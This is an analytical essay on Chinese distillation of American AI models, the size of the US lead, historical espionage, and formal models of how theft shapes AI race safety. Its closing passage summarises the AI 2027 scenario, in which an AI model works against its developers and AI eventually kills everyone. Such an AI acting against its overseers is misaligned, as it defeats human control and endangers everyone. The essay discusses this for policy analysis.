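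Wrong accusations also harm people who were never accused. When Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for a paper published in 2023, 42% said they were afraid to conduct research. American AI laboratories employ many Chinese-born researchers and would be seriously weakened if fear drove them away.

The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no cases brought out of bias, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias. He also said the threat from the Chinese government was real, and a recent conviction supported him on this. In November 2021 an Ohio jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine technology, and he later received a 20-year sentence.

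### What secrecy excuses

Officials and companies reply that they can't publish everything they know. If Anthropic described exactly how it recognises Moonshot's accounts, Moonshot would change them the same week, and if the NSA quoted an intercepted message, it might be unable to intercept more. So the lack of public proof is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be in an ordinary dispute.

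Secret evidence can be excellent or worthless, and readers who see only a published summary can't tell which. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures but published very little evidence, and many security experts were unconvinced. Most of the doubts went away in 2018, when the Justice Department released a complaint of more than 170 pages that traced the attack through email accounts and shared code. But in October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

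Accusers could let outsiders check more of their claims without revealing how they identified suspicious accounts. Anthropic, for example, could give an independent laboratory a sample of prompts from such accounts, mixed with similar prompts that no suspicious account had sent. The laboratory could then test a published Chinese model on all of them and report whether it showed signs of having been trained on the suspicious prompts more often than on the others.

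## How far copying explains China's progress

How much copying has helped China depends on how good Chinese models would be without it, which nobody can observe. A company cut off from Claude could still have improved its models by paying experts to write solutions, spending more on reinforcement learning, or distilling another Chinese company's published model.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide what Chinese models can do into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, engineers who return from American jobs, and the everyday help that Chinese programmers get from American models. Some of this is perfectly lawful. The post singles out distillation because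 it may matter a lot and looks relatively easy to stop.

Officials in Washington mostly agree that copying has contributed a lot to China's progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that companies which distil on an industrial scale develop models much faster and more cheaply, but they don't say in their summary how much faster. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

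### The size of the lead

A country's lead is the time its rival needs to match what it can do now. Nobody can observe that until the rival has done so, so evaluators usually measure how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics behind it. In the standard form of this method, a model of ability θ should score

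P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

on a test of difficulty b, where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the index estimates abilities and difficulties together, the models don't all have to take the same tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses similar statistics but runs the tests itself, including some that it keeps private. It examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at skill in cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have lately been Chinese.

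| Evaluator | Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
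| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The last row is the outlier. According to scaling01, the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability because it gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. But by late November the same index showed a large US lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, though part of that gap came from a recent change in the index's method. Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch estimate that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the overall gap might grow to nine months.

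A gap in points converts only roughly into months. Epoch AI found that the average gap between open and closed models this year was 8 points, and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would be nearly seven months, not four. The estimates presumably differ because the frontier rises in jumps as new models come out, so a rival can be many points behind a model released only recently.

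Percentage gaps are even less informative. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence. The Bloomberg figure compared a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 on a public benchmark with 83.4 for an Anthropic model. DeepSeek's model fell short of the maximum score by about 14% more than Anthropic's did, which may or may not represent many months of work. The gap between models' scores also shrinks as they approach the maximum on a test, even if no one is catching up.

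The forward-looking lead, which is the one that matters in a race, is probably longer than the table suggests. scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months. This projection is based on a short record, and Mythos's score is also an estimate. But Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, even while people kept saying China was about to catch up.

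### Why public tests may flatter a copy

A developer that distils another model chooses which questions to ask it, and has a strong incentive to ask ones that resemble well-known tests. Its own model then learns from thousands of good answers to such questions and may be much weaker at other tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 somewhat fit this pattern.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
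|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 nearly ties with the American models on mathematics and science but falls far behind on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and has not published. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's testing than DeepSeek's technical report suggests.

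This pattern has two possible explanations other than copying. Difficulty could explain most of it, because the mathematics tests are so easy for current models that none can fall far behind on them, and GLM-5.2 also does badly on ExploitBench, which is public but hard. A company that trained heavily on public test questions would also score better on public tests than on private ones, even if it had never used an American model.

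The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes a more specific test. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a lab distilling Claude can collect its answers about ordinary programming but few about writing exploits. A distilled model should therefore be strong in general but weak at hacking. Kimi K3 fits that description. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none.

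The argument doesn't fit other results. K3 is also weak at research-level mathematics, where scaling01 found it behind a seven-month-old American model, even though nobody blocks questions about mathematics. The agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling billions of tokens, so the argument predicts that its model GLM-5.2 would be further behind in cyber than in general ability. CAISI instead put it about six months behind in general ability and only four months behind in cyber. A simpler explanation for K3's scores is that it is behind on most kinds of hard tasks.

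### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with three Chinese laboratories but did not say how long the exchanges were. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange, though a long coding session can use many times that. For comparison, DeepSeek reported that it pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

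| Assumed average length | Total for 16 million exchanges | Share of V3's pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 8 billion | 0.05% |
| 2,000 tokens | 32 billion | 0.2% |
| 10,000 tokens | 160 billion | 1.1% |

Even at 2,000 tokens each, the longest length assumed, the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would total 380 billion tokens. That would be only 2.6% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data, and it would be divided among several companies.

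Post-training sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, so an amount of text that is negligible in pretraining can be very large in post-training. DeepSeek reported fine-tuning V3 on 1.5 million examples, and the Allen Institute for AI used about 940,000 for its Tülu 3 model. If the laboratories kept only the best tenth of their exchanges, 1.6 million would remain, slightly more than V3's whole set. The exchanges were unevenly divided among the laboratories. Before any filtering, DeepSeek's 150,000 would have equaled a tenth of V3's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax's 13 million could have filled it several times over.

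The answers were also much cheaper than human work. If an expert charges $50 to write a worked solution, 1.6 million solutions cost $80 million. Buying all 32 billion tokens from Claude at Fable's price of $50 per million costs $1.6 million. A company like Moonshot would also save time, because finding and managing thousands of experts takes months.

The money a Chinese company saves by training on Claude's answers instead of hiring experts does not measure how much ability it gains, because it could also have trained on another model. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, and any Chinese company could lawfully train on R1's written reasoning from then on. A company that lost access to Claude could therefore still learn from a model perhaps six months older. The leading Chinese laboratory at any given time would lose the most, because it has no stronger domestic model to learn from.

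In DeepSeek's own experiment, a small Qwen model learned far more from R1's solutions than from trial and error. The leading laboratories probably gained less from copying than this result suggests, because the Qwen model was much weaker than R1, and a model that can already solve most of the problems learns less from seeing the solutions.

### What Chinese developers did themselves

Some of the most important advances in Chinese models cannot be copied from a chatbot's answers. An answer from Claude contains no information about how Anthropic arranged its chips or what rule it used to adjust its model's weights.

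DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, stored its record of the conversation in compressed form, and the company reported that this cut the memory needed by 93% compared with its previous model. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit numbers. In early 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon, a rule for adjusting weights published by the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators, could match the standard method with about half the compute. The companies published these methods in enough detail for other developers to check and adopt them.

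DeepSeek also showed that it could teach a model to reason without giving it worked solutions to copy. It made R1-Zero by training V3's base model only on problems with checkable answers, and the model's success rate on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, only four months before R1 came out, and it hid o1's reasoning from customers. V3's training data included plenty of ChatGPT's text from the web, so R1-Zero wasn't free of American influence, but it is good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could follow a major American advance within months without training on many answers from American models.

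Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145 on the index, and xAI's Grok 4, which came out the same month, scored 147. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model and that xAI used about 100 times as many, though Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative. Distillation could produce such a result, but the agencies date Alibaba's distillation from late 2025, after this model came out. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took about the same compute as the Qwen model and scored 140.

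China must be more efficient in some way to be only months behind the United States. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis which found that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. With about a fifth of America's compute, a country that only repeated American methods would keep falling further behind. Copying could make up some of the difference, and so could better engineering, open American research or smuggled chips.

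Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation, according to Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques* (2026). The claim about architecture is plausible, and outsiders can partly check it, since anyone who downloads the weights can see how the model is built. K3 is also almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, and larger models generally do better. But the architecture is little evidence of what happened in post-training, where distillation would have helped, and a company can both improve its design and copy a competitor's answers.

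The timing of China's progress is also hard to reconcile with copying as the main cause. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published a report on distillation in October. Its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, estimates from Epoch's chart that the Chinese frontier was 26 points behind in September 2023, three points behind in January 2025 and nine behind by November 2025. Most of the catching up happened before or just as the alleged campaigns began in late 2024, and the gap grew over the following year, when they were supposedly most active. However, some earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and Chinese companies were so far behind in 2023 that their first gains were easy. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains, although it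 wants tougher action against distillation.

Some evidence suggests that copying played a larger role. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, which better fits the period of heavy distillation. He lists other possible explanations, including that following is easier than leading, that companies train for public tests, and that he had picked the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories. The acceleration mostly disappears on the ECI, where Anthropic improved faster than Moonshot or Zhipu.

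### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The nearest thing to an experiment began when American companies got better at blocking distillation. If Chinese developers depended on answers from American models, their work should have slowed down, and on 26 November Reuters reported that it had. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Reuters' story in The Business Times, said that Zhipu, or Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu did not immediately respond.

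A source at or near Moonshot gave a similar account in the fuller version that Boursorama published. The source said that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as training data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, and that the safeguards slowed Moonshot's development. Moonshot did not immediately respond either.

These sources deserve some weight because their account is embarrassing to the companies. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced K3's gains, but a person close to the company says that blocking distillation slowed the work, which undercuts that denial. However, the sources are anonymous, the claims about safeguards rest on one person for each company, and people working on a late product may prefer to blame Anthropic or Washington rather than their own engineering.

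Compute is the bigger complication. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and the Reuters sources expect it to delay both companies too. Moonshot rents its compute and prefers foreign suppliers. If it loses them entirely, it expects the usual six months between major releases to become a year or more, and its next flagship, K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. That longer delay is a forecast about access to chips. Moonshot released K2.5 in January and K3 in July, so on its normal schedule K4 would not be due until about January, and in early December it isn't late yet.

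That leaves GLM-5.5. Zhipu was also trying to build a much bigger model than before, with about 3 trillion weights compared with 750 billion in its existing one, and very large training runs often run into problems that have nothing to do with Anthropic. According to the source, Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year until the new chip rule threatened to push the release into 2027. If so, safeguards could explain only the slip from November to December, about a month, and they explain only part of that. The model may also turn out worse than it would have been without the safeguards.

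VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) suggests a way to separate the two causes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation should mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on compute should affect big pre-training runs. So far the pattern looks more like a shortage of chips, or trouble training at scale, than a shortage of other models' answers to train on. Zhipu released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro by the end of the month, but the flagship is late. Better evidence would be whether those intermediate models improved less than their predecessors did, preferably on private tests.

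Differences between the developers may also eventually help show whether the safeguards or overseas compute matters more. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese ones. All four should slow down if the safeguards matter most, but Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than the other two if overseas compute does.

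The most reasonable estimate for now is that distillation has saved the Chinese companies that relied on it most a few months, mainly in coding, reasoning and tool use, and has saved the industry as a whole much less. This estimate rests on indirect evidence, and records from inside Moonshot or Alibaba could easily change it. A few months would still be a large share of the US lead, which is only about half a year.

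### What espionage achieved in the past

Historians know more about older thefts because some of the thieves' archives have opened. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, uses the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service. The Stasi had logged each piece of information its informants sent, in enough detail to match it to an industry. Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany from 1970 to 1989 narrowed more in industries where the spies had delivered more information.

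"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that without East German espionage, the average productivity gap between West and East Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. A small number of high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the gain, which was greatest in industries already close to the West German level. There were also signs that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research. East Germany still remained far behind. In 1988, after years of spying and heavy spending, its engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a prototype one-megabit memory chip, but Japanese companies were already mass-producing such chips.

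Two of these findings suggest that copying could help Chinese AI companies more than it helped East Germany. The companies are close to the frontier, and a good worked solution to a hard problem is the kind of high-quality information that helped East Germany. The third finding doesn't seem to apply so far, since the companies accused of distillation also publish some of the best research on efficient training. It might apply later if copying remained cheap for long enough.

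The Soviet atomic bomb is the most famous case. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was close to a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that espionage had saved the Soviet project one to two years. It couldn't save more because the project was short of uranium, and the Soviets still had to find it, build reactors and extract plutonium. In 1951 the physicists who had checked the stolen design tested a lighter and more powerful one of their own. Espionage had sped up a programme that was already strong. China is now short of advanced chips, and collecting answers from Claude will not produce them.

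Andrea and Mauro Gilli explain in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) why copying weapons has become harder. Before the First World War, Germany had its own version of Britain's revolutionary battleship, HMS Dreadnought, within about three years. China began flying a stealth fighter in regular service more than a decade after the American F-22, despite extensive cyber espionage, and long had to rely on Russian engines. They argue that modern weapons depend on so many interacting parts and so much unwritten experience that blueprints are not enough, and a country also needs an industry almost as good as the one it is copying.

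This applies well to training frontier models, where much of the knowledge consists of what went wrong in earlier attempts. It applies badly to the finished model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model itself, while someone who copies the blueprints of an F-22 still has to build the aircraft.

### Why distillation rarely puts a follower ahead

A student model trained purely to imitate does best when it matches its teacher exactly. Developers can get somewhat further by filtering the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of a set of programming problems on any one attempt. If the developer asks four times and the attempts are independent, at least one will be right 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴), and an automatic test can identify the correct answer. A student trained only on those answers might become more reliable than its teacher. The developer can also combine the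 strengths of several teachers, as the agencies allege Moonshot did with 18 models.

If the teacher model never solves a problem, a developer has no solutions to copy, however many times it asks. To reach abilities that no available model has, a company needs its own reinforcement learning, its own new tasks and a lot of chips, as the leaders do. Distillation can get it to that point sooner and leave it more money for that work. This is probably the best reason to take distillation seriously even if its direct effect is modest.

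A copier also can't start until the leader releases its model to customers. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Fable 5, the first generally available model at about that level, launched on 9 June. A Chinese laboratory that got access that day and took only two weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them would still have been about four months behind Anthropic's staff. It would also have been copying a model that scaling01 thinks was a smaller, distilled version of Mythos. The wait gets longer when American companies keep their best models for internal use, and outside tests don't measure the resulting gap because they cover only models that evaluators can access.

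Stealing the weights would remove that wait. A thief could take a model before release, run it without its external safeguards, and train a student model on the full probabilities for every token rather than on the text alone. The thief would also get the hacking skills that separated the American models from Kimi K3 in the joint British and American tests, which customers can hardly reach through the public service.

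Without the know-how to build a successor, though, the thief would soon fall behind again. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a model stolen on the day it was finished would be about 14 points behind a year later. The stolen model could help build the next one by saving engineers some time if it only wrote good code, or by supplying the missing know-how as well if it could carry out most AI research on its own. In the second case, the thief's main constraint would be chips.

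## How theft changes the incentive to race

A developer can stop to test its model if it has a long lead, but it may not dare to if a rival is just behind. Theft can shorten the lead, and each side can also learn how long the lead is by spying. Two formal models help separate these effects. Neither includes theft, but both include the gap between the contestants and what the contestants know about it.

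### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

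A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, so ability usually decides the race when µ is large, but a weak team can often win by cutting corners when µ is small.

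Take an American team with a capability of 1.6 and a Chinese team with 1.2, and let µ = 2 and e = 1.

When neither team knows even its own capability, each sees an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But a disaster also becomes 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(2e), which here means complete safety.

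If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice of safety level is s = c/(1 + e), so stronger teams are more careful. The American team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the Chinese team chooses 0.6. The American team wins the race with a score of 0.8 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

If both capabilities are known, the American team sets its safety level according to what the Chinese team could do. At maximum enmity, the Chinese team has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.2. To be sure of winning, the American team has to match that score, so its safety level can be no higher than 0.4, and the chance of disaster is now 60%.

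Lower enmity makes the race much safer. At e = 0.5, the American team can choose a safety level of 0.8 even though both teams know everything. If the American team wins, the Chinese team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. To win instead, the Chinese team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would reduce its expected payoff to less than 0.4, so it lets the American team win.

These results depend on the race being close. If the Chinese team's capability were only 0.2, an American team that knew this could take every precaution and still win. If it didn't know, it would again choose 0.8 and take an unnecessary 20% risk.

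The paper's formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of teams.

| µ | Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but more knowledge does not always mean more danger. In the second row, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such cases in the body of their paper, although their abstract claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other. Complete ignorance is no longer realistic, since developers now test their models constantly and have a fair idea of how good they are. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, and either can be safer.

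### When luck matters

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

P = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m measures how decisive the race is. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the stronger team wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. The older model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

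Luck makes corner-cutting less tempting, because a small gain in score raises the chance of winning only slightly. It also affects whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, this knowledge makes the race safer when m is below about 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous when m is above that. Weak teams learn that they are too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile, while evenly matched teams learn that a small gain could decide the race. When luck matters more, a small gain is less likely to decide the race, so the first effect outweighs the second.

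They suspect that races become more decisive as the technology gets closer. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they were spending heavily to build it faster. If AI develops in the same way, a spy's report that would calm both sides this year could frighten them later.

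Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser also tests dangerous systems, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. Stealing a model's weights creates this situation because two organisations then have the system.

Both models assume that caution slows a developer down. A month of testing does, but some safety work also improves the product, since customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions. Both models also fix each side's capability in advance, but theft changes it.

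### Four effects of theft

A leading developer gains less from investing in research if its results leak. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, then nothing. With a 12-month lead, the developer makes a profit of $2 billion. If copying cuts the lead to three months, the developer loses $7 billion and would have done better not to build the model. Weaker incentives to invest would slow the race, which people worried about safety might welcome.

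Unlike in the example, a company often keeps its profits after a rival catches up, because customers stay with a supplier they trust. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although their models are only about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A close rival can also make a company invest more. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in data on British companies that competition tends to encourage innovation among companies at a similar technological level, because each wants to get ahead of the others. A government that pays for AI for military reasons doesn't need it to make a profit. The loss of incentive therefore matters most for commercial developers whose customers would readily switch to a cheap copy. So far there is little sign of this loss among the leading companies. Anthropic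 is preparing a share listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, so investors evidently don't expect copying to destroy its profits.

Theft also leaves the leading developer less time for safety work. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and needs six months of safety work before it can release a powerful system with reasonable confidence. It can do all the work and still finish six months ahead. If a rival steals enough to cut the lead to three months, the developer must either drop half the work or finish second.

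Suppose the system also has a 40% chance of causing a disaster without safety work, and every three months of work halve that risk. Three months would bring it down to 20%, and six months to 10%. The developer knows that 20% is too high. But if it expects the rival to do no safety work, waiting means that the rival releases first at 40%, so releasing at 20% looks like the responsible choice. Anyone who makes this argument has to defend the assumption about the rival. If the rival would also do three months of work, its release would carry the same 20% risk, and the developer wouldn't make anyone safer by releasing first.

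The argument also assumes that the leader would have spent the extra time on safety, when it might have spent it on getting further ahead. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but Zvi thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The loss of time matters most when a dangerous threshold is near, the leader is sincerely worried about it, and the theft is large and sudden. In the two-team example with maximum enmity, a theft that raised the Chinese team's capability from 0.6 to 1.2 would cut the American team's safety from 1 to 0.4.

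A follower that can copy, on the other hand, may have less reason to take risks of its own. It can let the leader run a dangerous experiment and get the results a few months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader, where there is less wind. It uses the term "drafting" rather than "distillation" because followers also save effort by buying older training tasks cheaply and reading about methods that others have already proved.

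This effect depends on the follower being content with second place. Cyclists who draft often sprint past the leader near the finish, and a Chinese developer might likewise save its money for a late attempt to take the lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a model in which a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. By helping the follower catch up, copying can therefore lead it to take a gamble that copying had seemed to make unnecessary. A copier will probably stay cautious as long as it can keep copying, is only modestly hostile to the leader, and is in a market where a delay of a few months does it little harm, such as selling software to factories. It won't stay cautious if it believes that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate everyone else.

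A follower that depends on copying also gains less when the leader slows down. If the leader stopped improving for six months, a follower seven months behind would cut the gap to one month if it made all its own progress, but only to four months if half its progress came from the leader's newest work. In practice the copier would do somewhat better, because it could keep studying models the leader had already released. ChinaTalk applies the same reasoning to release dates. If copying is worth six months to Chinese companies and American companies hold their models back for six months longer, the Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

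Spying can also change what rivals believe, and secrecy encourages spying. In April 2026, when Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that if Beijing wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it". If Beijing had been imagining something much worse, a spy who brought back only the test results could weaken its incentive to race.

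In 1957 the US Air Force feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. By 1961 the United States had discovered, largely from satellite photographs, that the Soviets had four, while it had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented a dangerous build-up. That is possible, but the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning how few the Soviets had. Similarly, when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but hardly anyone followed him and the work continued.

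Discovering that a rival is close can instead make a country race harder. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, after the Americans had underestimated its satellite programme and given their own a low priority. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. Spying is therefore most likely to calm a race early on, when fears are exaggerated and the gap is wide. It makes the race more dangerous when the gap is narrow and both sides expect it to end soon.

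The main effect of theft depends largely on what the follower takes. A follower can distil a model only after its release, so distillation mostly reduces the leader's profits and keeps the follower dependent. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model cuts the time for safety far more and gives a second organisation a dangerous system. Stealing test results or research plans mainly changes beliefs. Since the American lead is only about half a year, the lost time probably matters most to people who think AI will soon reach a dangerous threshold. For those who expect steady improvement with no threshold, theft is mostly a commercial loss.

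### Securing the laboratories first

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead is worthless if a rival can steal it, and that American laboratories protected their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up. He worried about the theft of model weights, but even more about the theft of ideas behind new training methods, which an engineer can explain in an hour. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States take its time over safety during the most dangerous period, so he wanted isolated data centres, strict vetting of staff and help from the intelligence agencies.

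Aschenbrenner also predicted that, without such measures, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Those 24 months ended in June 2026. There is no public evidence of a leak on the scale he feared, although a successful one might well remain secret. The best-documented case, Linwei Ding's theft from Google, happened before he made the prediction.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, illustrates this fear. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that greatly speeds up AI research. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to copy pieces of the model's weights from many servers at once. A monitoring program detects the transfer too late to stop it. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese national champion, but they do little immediate damage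 because China has moved much of its computing power to a heavily guarded, isolated site.

The theft matters most to the plot eight months later, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee in charge has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing the lead, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and humanity survives.

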